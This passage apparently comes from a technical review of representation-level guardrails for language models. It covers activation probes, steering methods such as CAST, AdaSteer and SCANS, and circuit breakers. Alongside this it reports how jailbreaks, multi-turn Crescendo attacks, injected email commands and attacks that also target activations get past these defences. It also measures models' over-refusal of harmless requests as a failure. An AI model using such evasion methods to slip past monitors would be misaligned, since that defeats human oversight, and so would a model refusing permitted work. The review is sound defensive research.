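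The direction for unsafe tool use was almost at right angles to the one for harmful content. A probe trained only on harmful requests would therefore be a poor monitor for an agent's actions.

TACIT is a detector that passes a complete record of an agent's run through a frozen language model and classifies the activations with a linear probe. A more elaborate version combines several layers. Performance on six benchmarks is measured in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. AgentDoG, the strongest guard model tested, was used as released.

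| Detector | Training data included all six benchmarks | Each benchmark held out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B, linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT on Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT on Llama 3.1 8B, several layers | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The AgentDoG scores differ only because the two tests used different sets of runs. TACIT's large lead mostly disappeared on unfamiliar benchmarks, and the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell behind AgentDoG. A developer who wants the higher scores will need labelled runs from the environment where the agent works.

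Reading activations was competitive with fine-tuning the whole model when both used the same training data. Fully fine-tuning Qwen3-4B gave a macro-F1 of about 84, between the scores of the two versions of TACIT. The probe had about one millionth as many trained parameters. It also gave a verdict in 40 milliseconds, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard, a guard model of the same size that generates its verdict as text.

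TACIT, Jiao and Anderson's detector, reads the activations of its own language model, so it can monitor an agent whose activations are inaccessible. This requires an extra pass over the record of the run. The detector was tested on complete runs, but to stop an unauthorised payment it would have to classify a partial run before the payment call takes effect.

### One million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

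| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct. If the service blocks every request that raises an alarm, it blocks more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.97, similar to the best results in *SoK*.

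Detecting every harmful request would add only 50 correct alarms and raise precision to 9.1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49% if the detector still caught 95% of the harmful requests, but in practice a stricter threshold usually misses more of them. A false-alarm rate of 4.7%, the highest implied by the per-layer classifiers' results, would produce about 47,000 false alarms.

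Checking a million requests takes about 28 hours of computing at 0.1 seconds per request, and 22 to 51 days at the 1.9 to 4.4 seconds that layer removal and token replacement need. Most of the 0.1 seconds is probably the model's ordinary run, which the service has to do anyway if it reads the activations of the model that answers.

### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, its language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind this deployment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble useful ones about defending a system, so the researchers trained and tested the probes on harmless prompts chosen to look like attacks, as well as on ordinary ones. The probes read a layer from the middle of the model, which the researchers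 chose without causal tracing.

The main difficulty was detecting harm in long prompts. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a long harmless document can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose each harmful token scores 5 and every other token scores −1. If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 2 and the probe raises an alarm. With the same 50 tokens in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.97 and the probe raises no alarm. Using the highest single score instead gives 5 in both cases, but it also gives a long harmless prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm.

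Kramár and colleagues developed several ways to combine the scores. One probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. Another has several sets of weights, takes the highest token score for each set and adds those scores. These probes handled long prompts better than earlier designs, although they were trained only on shorter ones. Reaching similar results by training on long prompts would have taken more than ten times the resources.

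Their best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The best results came from a system that accepts requests with a very low probe score, flags those with a very high one, and sends the rest to Gemini. When it sent 8% of the prompts to Gemini, the system made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. In the example above, that would mean 80,000 calls to Gemini instead of a million. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the detector.

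Anthropic has studied a similar combination. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence with separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also tests a linear probe that reads all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. At that threshold, the probe was nearly as robust to attacks as separate fine-tuned classifiers, and combining it with one of them improved robustness and reduced computation. The researchers suggest that such probes could serve as the first stage of a larger system.

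Both companies use the probe as a first filter that takes little compute, followed by a slower classifier. That arrangement suits rare harms. If the second classifier correctly rejected 99% of the false alarms in the example, only about 100 of the 9,990 would remain. The improvement would be smaller if the probe and the second classifier tended to make the same mistakes.

### When blocking is enough

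To block a request, a system only needs to predict reliably that it is harmful. A probe can do this using a signal that has no effect on the model's answer, as long as that signal keeps accompanying harmful requests. A detector therefore doesn't need causal tracing, although tracing may help identify signals that are less likely to fail on new kinds of prompts. But correcting the answer requires a direction that changes what the model does, and the triage study by Basu and colleagues shows that a near-perfect probe doesn't guarantee one.

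A probe is often sufficient when no part of the answer is worth keeping. If someone asks for working malware, the service can refuse the whole request without identifying which layer would have produced the code. The same is true of an unauthorised payment, provided that the probe flags it before the money is sent.

Blocking works less well when a harmful command appears within legitimate work. Suppose an agent is summarising 50 emails and one contains an injected command. Stopping the agent prevents the attack but leaves the user without a summary, and it lets anyone who can send an email interrupt the agent's work. If the detector can identify that email, removing it might solve the problem without editing activations. Otherwise, the system needs a way to make the model ignore the command and continue.

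Detection alone also can't fix over-refusal. Latent Guard correctly classified most of the harmless requests that the three models had refused, but to answer them, the system would still have to send them to another model or change how the original one responds.

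## Steering or retraining representations without causal attribution

A detector can block a request, but changing the model's answer requires editing its activations or the weights that produce them. Most defences that do this choose which layers to edit without causal tracing, either by trying several and keeping the best or by using the middle of the network. The design effort goes into deciding when to intervene and how strongly.

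### A fixed vector refuses harmless requests too

The simplest defence adds one refusal vector to every prompt. The usual estimate is a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, which do not have to form pairs:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average activation and $\alpha$ the strength. There is no decision rule, since every prompt gets the same push.

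In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha estimated such a vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding it at every token made three models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B) refuse 97% to 100% of 100 ordinary requests. Subtracting it made them comply with 80% to 85% of harmful requests. The vector therefore controls refusal very well, but adding it this way makes the models useless because they refuse almost everything.

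Weaker steering has smaller side effects. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tried three strengths of refusal steering and chose the one that gave the best defence with an acceptable increase in refusals, about 10 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A single vector may also miss some kinds of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, even five directions together did not fully capture refusals outside the context of safety training.

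Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues named in 2023, often uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead of averaging the differences between contrast pairs. The two methods can give different results. If one pair differs by (3, 0) and another by (−3, 0), the average difference is zero, but PCA still returns the first axis. PCA returns the intended contrast only if that contrast is the largest source of variation.

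### CAST: steering when a prompt meets a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a gate in front of the refusal vector. Their method, CAST, uses a second vector $c$, the condition vector, which represents a class of prompts such as harmful ones:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big) \cdot \alpha v$$

The term $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. The function $f$ equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. For some layers the rule is reversed, and $f$ equals 1 when the similarity is below $\theta$.

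This similarity measures how much of the activation lies along the line through $c$, regardless of direction. For example, if $c = (1, 0)$, the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) have the projections (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the cosine between each activation and its projection is 0.6. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opened at layer 7 when the similarity was below 0.048, so it selected prompts whose activations were almost at right angles to the condition vector. Such a gate can still separate the two groups, but a high score doesn't mean "more harmful".

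To build the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, which gave 10,000 pairs. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched them with harmless instructions from Alpaca. They computed both vectors with PCA, then searched for the gate layer, threshold and direction of comparison that gave the best F1 score.

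They tested the result on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used for fitting:

| Model | Harmful refused: before | Harmful refused: with CAST | Harmless refused: before | Harmless refused: with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought much weaker models to about that level without changing their weights. The harmless prompts were easy, though, because they came from Alpaca, as did the harmless prompts used to fit the gate.

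Developers can also combine conditions, for example to have the model refuse anything that is either hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. They can reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything outside a category, which would suit an assistant meant only for health questions. Such restrictions worked better for categories that differ sharply from the others, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions. Rules that add refusal for some categories and remove it for others sometimes interfered with each other.

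According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplemented CAST from its public code, the gate checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. It therefore cannot detect danger that appears only in the answer.

*PatchBench* (2026) isolates the effect of CAST's gate by giving CAST and plain steering the same refusal vector at the same strength. However, it selects that strength for plain steering, which has to limit the damage it does on harmless prompts. CAST might tolerate a higher strength, so the comparison could underestimate it.

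### AdaSteer: a strength fitted to each prompt

Jailbreaks are harder for a gate because they are written to look unlike plain harmful requests. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the strength of steering instead of switching it on or off. They first compute two directions:

- The rejection direction $d_{RD}$ is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, minus the average for harmful requests that it answered.
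- The harmfulness direction $d_{HD}$ is the average for harmless requests that it answered, minus the average for harmful requests that it answered. Despite its name, it points towards harmless.

The first contrast is cleaner than AdvBench against Alpaca because both of its groups are harmful, so the general difference between dangerous and ordinary topics should largely cancel out.

A prompt's position along each direction then sets the strength:

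$$\lambda_r = w_r \cdot pos_{RD} + b_r, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c \cdot pos_{HD} + b_c$$

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_{RD} + \lambda_c v_{HD}$$

To fit the first line, Zhao, Guo and colleagues took harmful requests that the model answered and recorded how strong a push each needed before the model refused. Prompts further from refusal needed a stronger push. They fitted the second line to harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, then adjusted both on a small set of jailbreaks. (They call this logistic regression, but the printed formulas are straight lines.)

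AdaSteer is presented as steering in two directions, but the published formula for the second vector is

$$v_{HD} = d_{RD}\,(d_{RD}^{\mathsf{T}} d_{HD})$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so $v_{HD}$ is a multiple of the rejection direction. AdaSteer as printed thus measures a prompt's position along two directions but changes it along only one. If that number is −0.5 and $v_{RD}$ equals $d_{RD}$, the net push towards refusal is $\lambda_r - 0.5\lambda_c$. On Llama 3.1, AutoDAN jailbreaks received average strengths of $\lambda_r = 0.22$ and $\lambda_c = 0.03$, which would give a net push of 0.22 − 0.015, or about 0.2 towards refusal. XSTest prompts received 0.08 and 0.32, which would give 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08, a push away from refusal.

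An ablation fits this reading. When the researchers replaced $v_{HD}$ with the reversed rejection vector, the defence blocked 92.1% of jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 instead of 91.9%, and the model answered 95.2% of harmless look-alikes instead of 97.8%. Removing the second vector left the defence as strong, but the model then answered only 74.4% of the look-alikes. Pushing some prompts away from refusal seems to matter more than the exact vector used.

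The main experiment compared AdaSteer with other steering defences, including CAST, on seven kinds of jailbreak. Jailbreak Antidote edits only a small share of each activation's entries, and Surgical removes a direction associated with false refusals. In each cell, the first number is the share of attacks blocked, and the second is the share of harmless prompts answered. These harmless prompts come from XSTest and OKTest and resemble harmful ones.

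| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% / 94.4% | 41.4% / 95.0% | 30.3% / 86.3% |
| CAST | 63.4% / 95.0% | 42.0% / 95.6% | 34.1% / 82.0% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6% / 91.5% | 69.6% / 92.2% | 41.6% / 83.4% |
| Surgical | 75.7% / 82.4% | 40.0% / 95.3% | 79.0% / 90.5% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% / 97.9% | 91.7% / 91.1% | 85.9% / 92.8% |

(The paper prints an average of 38.1% for undefended Llama 3.1, but its seven separate results average 44.6%.)

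AdaSteer blocked the most attacks on every model, and on two of the three it also made the model answer more harmless prompts than before. GCG was the exception among attack types, since AdaSteer blocked 86% of GCG attacks on Gemma 2 while the undefended model blocked 90%.

CAST did almost nothing on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Zhao, Guo and colleagues attribute this to CAST's gate, which separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones but misses jailbreaks that imitate harmless prompts. Their explanation is plausible, but AdaSteer had a small set of jailbreaks for tuning, and CAST might also do better if its gate were fitted to jailbreaks.

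Gating, or steering only when a detector fires, can work against a jailbreak. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) fitted the detector and a refusal direction on AdvBench. On 300 harmful prompts, prefix injection, which gets the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, succeeded 96.3% of the time without the defence and 4.0% with it. The result covers only this type of attack, but it held when the researchers refitted the direction with three random seeds and when judges from other model families scored the answers.

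*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a steering function on simulated jailbroken activations, so it needs no jailbreak examples. The function is designed to be close to zero on harmless prompts and strong near the simulated attacks. The researchers report consistent protection across six families of jailbreak.

AdaSteer improved the defence of Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Zhao, Guo and colleagues say they did not test it on models above 30 billion parameters.

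### SCANS: steering against over-refusal

In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao start from the opposite problem. Llama 2 7B Chat refuses to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, for example. Their method pushes activations towards refusal for harmful prompts and away from it for harmless ones:

$$h' = h + \sigma(q)\,\alpha v, \qquad \sigma(q) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } s_q < T \\ +1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

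The score $s_q$ measures how harmful the prompt $q$ looks, and $T$ is a threshold. To compute the score, SCANS adds an agreeable word such as "Sure" after the prompt. At several layers, it subtracts the activation at that word from the activation at the end of the prompt. It then takes the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference for known harmful prompts, and averages over the layers. SCANS adds the word because, when a model is about to refuse a harmless prompt, the activation at the end of the prompt looks much like that of a harmful one. Such harmless prompts are easier to tell apart from harmful ones once the answer has begun with "Sure".

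Cao and colleagues chose which layers to steer by converting the refusal vector into words. They multiplied it by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token scores. In Llama 2 7B, "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot" were among the highest-scoring tokens for layers 10 to 20, while earlier and later layers gave no such words. This method shows which words the vector is close to, but doesn't test which layers produce a refusal.

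| Model | XSTest, harmless refused | OKTest, harmless refused | XSTest, harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 100% → 93.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 99.5% → 97.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 88.0% → 87.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 98.0% → 93.5% |
| Average | 32.5% → 7.8% | 28.1% → 1.7% | 96.4% → 92.9% |

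Cao and colleagues report that SCANS reduced false refusal rates by 24.7% on XSTest and 26.3% on OKTest, measured in percentage points. The relative reductions are larger, at about three quarters on XSTest and 94% on OKTest.

SCANS also reduced refusals of harmful XSTest prompts by 3.5 points, because when it fails to recognise a harmful prompt, it subtracts the refusal vector and so helps the attacker. CAST leaves the model alone when it makes the same mistake, so the model may still refuse. SCANS suits a model that refuses too much and faces few deliberate attacks.

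### Editing the features of a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far move the whole activation along one direction. *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to change only the parts that concern safety. It passes the activation through a sparse autoencoder, edits some of the resulting feature values $z$ and converts $z$ back into an activation.

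The features come from contrast pairs. The set $I_+$ contains every feature with an average above zero on the desired examples and exactly zero on the undesired ones, and $I_-$ contains the reverse. The edit is

$$z'_j = \begin{cases} z_j + k\,\bar{z}^{+}_j & \text{if } j \in I_+ \\ 0 & \text{if } j \in I_- \\ z_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{z}^{+}_j$ is the feature's average on the desired examples and $k$ the strength.

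The selection rule is both stricter and looser than the paper's description of the features as consistently active on one side. Feature values can't be negative, so an average of exactly zero means the feature never fired on that side. The rule therefore rejects a feature that fires on 99 of 100 refusals and one compliant answer, but accepts one that fires on a single refusal, perhaps because of an unusual word, and on no compliant answers. The rule also depends on dataset size, because each added example gives a useful feature another chance to fire once on the wrong side.

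He and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B-it, editing layer 10. On 200 AdvBench prompts, the model refused 94% without steering, 99% with an average difference over contrast pairs and 100% with sparse steering. The last two differ by only two prompts, so text quality is a better argument for sparse steering. Averaged over tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness, grammar errors per 100 tokens rose from 0.87 without steering to 1.18 with the average difference and 0.95 with sparse steering. When one edit had to serve all three goals, the average difference gave a refusal rate of 96% and an error rate of 1.40, compared with 98% and 1.12 for sparse steering.

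The safety test contained no harmless prompts, so a refusal rate of 100% can't rule out that the edited model refuses almost everything. It contained no jailbreaks either. Encoding and decoding activations also adds computation whenever the model runs, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

CC-Delta, a later method from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), compares the same harmful request alone and inside a jailbreak, and selects features by how they change between the two. Because the request stays the same, the comparison isolates the jailbreak's effect on it. Accuracy on the MMLU exam held up in three of the four models tested.

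### Circuit breakers retrain the activations

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) present the best-known method that retrains representations instead of steering them. They argue that refusal training only teaches a model to begin by refusing, so its harmful abilities remain intact if an attack gets past that first step. Their method, representation rerouting, trains the model so that activations that would have led to a harmful answer no longer do.

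Training uses two datasets. The circuit-breaker set $x_s$ contains harmful text, and the retain set $x_r$ contains ordinary conversations and other text on which the model should stay the same. At each step, the original model and the model in training process the same text, and two losses compare their activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\ \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)$$

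$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert \mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

If the original activation for a harmful passage is (3, 4) and the new one is the same, the cosine is 1 and the loss is at its maximum. If training turns the new activation to (4, −3), at right angles to the old one, the loss is zero. Turning it further makes the cosine negative, but ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss stays at zero. The second loss penalises any change on the retain set.

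The total loss is $c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r$. Over training, the weight $c_s$ falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, while $c_r$ rises from zero to $\alpha/2$. Training therefore starts by disrupting harmful activations and gives increasing weight to preserving the rest. Training changes only small added matrices (LoRA adapters), and the finished model needs no extra computation.

When a safety-trained model refuses a prompt, it doesn't produce the activations that need rerouting. Zou and colleagues solved this by removing the harmful requests from the circuit-breaker set and keeping only the harmful answers. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusals.

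In their tests, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores on a general conversation benchmark hardly changed. The retain set included XSTest, so XSTest is not an independent measure of over-refusal for these models.

The case for the method rests on one claim, that the activations behind a harmful answer are the same whatever attack produced it. If so, training on harmful answers covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Later evaluations weaken that claim:

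- Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to one of the original attacks. It optimises the vectors that represent the input tokens, which requires the model's weights. Zou and colleagues had called this an unrealistically strong attack, and in their own test it succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3.
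- *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. It succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts against the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model, only slightly less often than against the original model.
- *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Bailey and others in which attackers optimised for a harmful answer and for harmless-looking activations at the same time. Such attacks systematically bypassed leading defences that depend on activations.

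The Crescendo result matters most for ordinary use, because a user can hold a long conversation without access to the weights. An answer reached in small steps may have activations unlike those in the circuit-breaker set. The original figures still show a large improvement against single-prompt attacks, the kind that most of the steering methods above were tested against.

### What a successful edit says about causes

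None of these methods traces causes before changing the representations, but each steering experiment is itself an intervention. If adding a vector at layer 15 increases refusals and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, then changing the activation along the first vector's direction causes refusals under those conditions. The experiment doesn't show which later components respond to the edit, because everything after layer 15 receives the changed activation.

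Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced those components for refusal steering, in the three models mentioned above. They ran the same prompt with and without the vector and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the answer. They did this for every token of the answer at which the two runs disagreed. Then they kept only the most important connections, reset all the others to their unsteered values and measured how much of the steering effect survived:

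$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the steered and unsteered tokens, measured with the selected connections ($C$), with none ($\varnothing$) and with the whole model ($M$). If $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with the selected connections, faithfulness is (4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.85.

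About 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to reach 0.85, and the rest together had almost no effect. The pathway also depended little on how the vector was made. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-of-means vector with two vectors learned by training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their pathways overlapped by about 90% or more, and each vector worked well through the others' pathways.

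They then separated the attention scores from the values, the information that attention copies from earlier positions. Each row of the table corresponds to blocking one route by which the vector could act.

| Blocked route | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | 8.8% |
| Attention values, including changes passed on by earlier layers | 64.0% |
| Attention values, direct effect of the vector only | 47.0% |
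| MLP blocks, direct effect of the vector only | 45.2% |

Refusal steering therefore acts mostly by changing what attention copies and what the MLP blocks compute. Changes in which tokens the model attends to contribute little on average, though in Llama 3.2 3B, freezing the attention scores reduced the effect on harmful prompts by 15%.

This result is compatible with Ganguli and Moraffah's finding that patching most attention blocks had almost no effect. They studied what separates a harmful request from a harmless one in an unsteered model, while Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha studied which components transmit the effect of steering. A component can transmit that effect without normally determining whether the model refuses. Developers need the findings on steered models to make steering more precise, and those on unsteered models to understand why a model refuses.

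In the same analysis, Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and kept most of its effect. In an extreme case, nine of the 3,072 entries in Llama's vector were enough to keep attack success on an unfamiliar benchmark within about 5% of its value with the full vector. This might allow edits with fewer side effects, though they did not build a defence that uses it. They also traced only prompts on which steering had succeeded, at one steering layer per model, so the results can't explain why steering sometimes fails.

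Researchers can audit a retrained model in a similar way. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) extracts the direction that the training added and runs three tests on it. The first two test whether the direction accounts for the defence, by adding it to the original model to see if it causes refusals of jailbreaks, and by subtracting it from the retrained model to see if that undoes the defence. The third tests whether the direction is selective, by checking whether adding it makes the original model refuse harmless prompts. The paper describes its results on four further models as partial replications. In GPT-OSS, adding the direction made the original model refuse 53% of jailbreaks, but the other two tests failed an output-quality check.

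### Robustness or constant refusal after AdaSteer

Ganguli and Moraffah found that adding AdaSteer to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the mean indirect effect across layers from 0.0119 to 0.0007 in their patching test. They conclude that the defence makes the model highly resistant to changes in its activations.

A model that refused every prompt would produce the same result. Suppose three models give these distances between the harmful and harmless outputs:

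| Model | Before patching | After patching | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful prompts, but a patch weakens the refusal | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Refuses harmful prompts firmly and answers harmless ones | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Refuses everything in the same words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The indirect effect can't distinguish the second model, which is robust, from the third, which is useless. The distance before patching would distinguish them, and so would the refusal rate on the harmless prompts. Ganguli and Moraffah report neither measurement for the model with AdaSteer.

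The original AdaSteer experiments make constant refusal unlikely. In those experiments, the same Qwen model answered 91.1% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with AdaSteer, compared with 95.0% without it. This evidence applies here only if Ganguli and Moraffah's version of AdaSteer behaved the same way.

Less dramatic explanations for the drop are also possible. The mean combines positive effects in the late layers with a negative one in the last layer, so they can partly cancel. If AdaSteer pushes the probability of a refusal close to 1, a patch may weaken the refusal considerably inside the network but barely change the output. AdaSteer also edits every layer, so when a patch at one layer moves the activations towards the harmless run, the edits at later layers can push them back.

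This last mechanism would provide real resistance, but only to a patch at a single layer. A jailbreak changes the prompt itself, which also changes the positions AdaSteer uses to calculate steering strength. The audit used plain harmful requests, so its result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Repeating the audit on jailbreaks, and reporting the distance before patching, would show whether AdaSteer still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones under attack.

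## Testing a representation-level guardrail before relying on it

A guardrail that refuses every prompt will block every attack, so a developer needs to run several tests, with the guardrail off and on. The developer should choose the layer, strength and threshold beforehand, using prompts that are not in the tests.

The comparison should also include a written instruction in the prompt, which takes little effort to add. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 ways of making Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. The concepts had little to do with refusal, so a guardrail might do better than a prompt, but its developer should test this.

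### Six tests in order

| Test | What failure looks like | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | The model gives usable help | Attack success rate, judged on whole answers |
| Jailbreaks from unseen families | Familiar attacks fail but new ones succeed | Attack success rate for each family, including the worst |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | The model refuses or gives an evasive answer | Over-refusal rate |
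| General ability | Wrong answers, clumsy text or ignored instructions | Change in accuracy, fluency and relevance |
| Long tasks | An attack succeeds late in the task, or the agent abandons legitimate work | Attack success by step, missed attacks by prompt length, completed tasks |
| Attackers who know the defence | Attacks succeed once the attacker adjusts them | Attack success rate by number of attempts |

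The first test uses plainly harmful requests, because it takes little effort and a guardrail that fails it needs no further testing. Passing is weak evidence that the guardrail works, since many safety-trained models refuse nearly all such requests without one.

Results on one family of jailbreaks may not carry over to another. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks. When they wrapped the requests in published jailbreaks that the probe had not been trained on, it missed 70%. The probe they selected for further work missed 2% of those jailbreaks, but 42% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

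The harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also need to be new to the guardrail. XSTest, for example, was not new to circuit breakers. *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that circuit breakers sharply increased over-refusal on OR-Bench, another set of borderline requests.

Tests of general ability should cover more than exams in English. Yang and colleagues had a language model score fluency from 0 to 2. Steering Gemma 2 2B with a plain average difference lowered the score by 0.26 in English and by an average of 0.58 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A written instruction lowered it by less than 0.02 in both cases. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measures side effects across 67 behaviours in settings from coding to sensitive requests, points out that a side effect can appear only if the prompt gives the behaviour a chance to occur. A multiple-choice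 exam, for example, can't show that a guardrail has made the model's code worse.

Long tasks need a separate test because, as the prompt-injection experiments showed, an edit can work at an agent's first step and fail several steps later. Detectors can also fail on long inputs. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks within long prompts.

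### Steering that passed the ordinary checks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering methods that would have passed most of these tests but failed on jailbreaks. They wanted models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, but keep refusing harmful ones.

They compared five methods:

- DiffMean adds the average difference between desired and undesired answers.
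- LinearProbe adds the weight vector of a probe trained on the same answers.
- SSV trains a vector directly to make the desired answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines the training goals of the probe and SSV.
- PartialOR finds a direction for false refusals, takes out the part it shares with proper refusals, and removes what is left from the activations.

Each method learned from 256 examples. PartialOR protects proper refusals by design. For the other four, Goyal and Daumé expanded the desired examples to include harmful requests paired with refusals. They then used 100 validation examples to choose the layer, token position and strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless look-alikes and compliance with harmful requests.

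The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench. The jailbreak test added each of 25 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakHub, a collection of real-world attacks, to the start of each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 prompts. The guard model Llama Guard 2 classified the answers as harmful or not. Each range in the table covers the five methods.

| Model | Look-alikes answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
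|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 88–94% | 97% → 87–98% | 55% → 25–36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 88–94% | 88% → 85–93% | 60% → 42–55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 84–100% | 95% → 87–96% | 92% → 77–84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72–81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44–50% |

Safety on jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The largest drop, with LinearProbe on Llama 3.1 8B, was 30 percentage points, or 55% of the original score. On Gemma 2, every method improved safety on plain harmful requests by 4 points but reduced it on jailbreaks by 10 to 16 points.

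The evaluation also measured general ability, using MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy did not decline significantly except with SSV on Qwen, where MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33%. A developer who tested only look-alikes, general ability and plain harmful requests would have approved most of these edits.

To see how the checks could miss the problem, suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's score along some direction is above zero:

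| Request | Score before steering | Score after subtracting 2 | Response after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 6 | 4 | Refuses |
| The same request in a jailbreak | 1 | −1 | Answers |
| Harmless look-alike | 0.5 | −1.5 | Answers |

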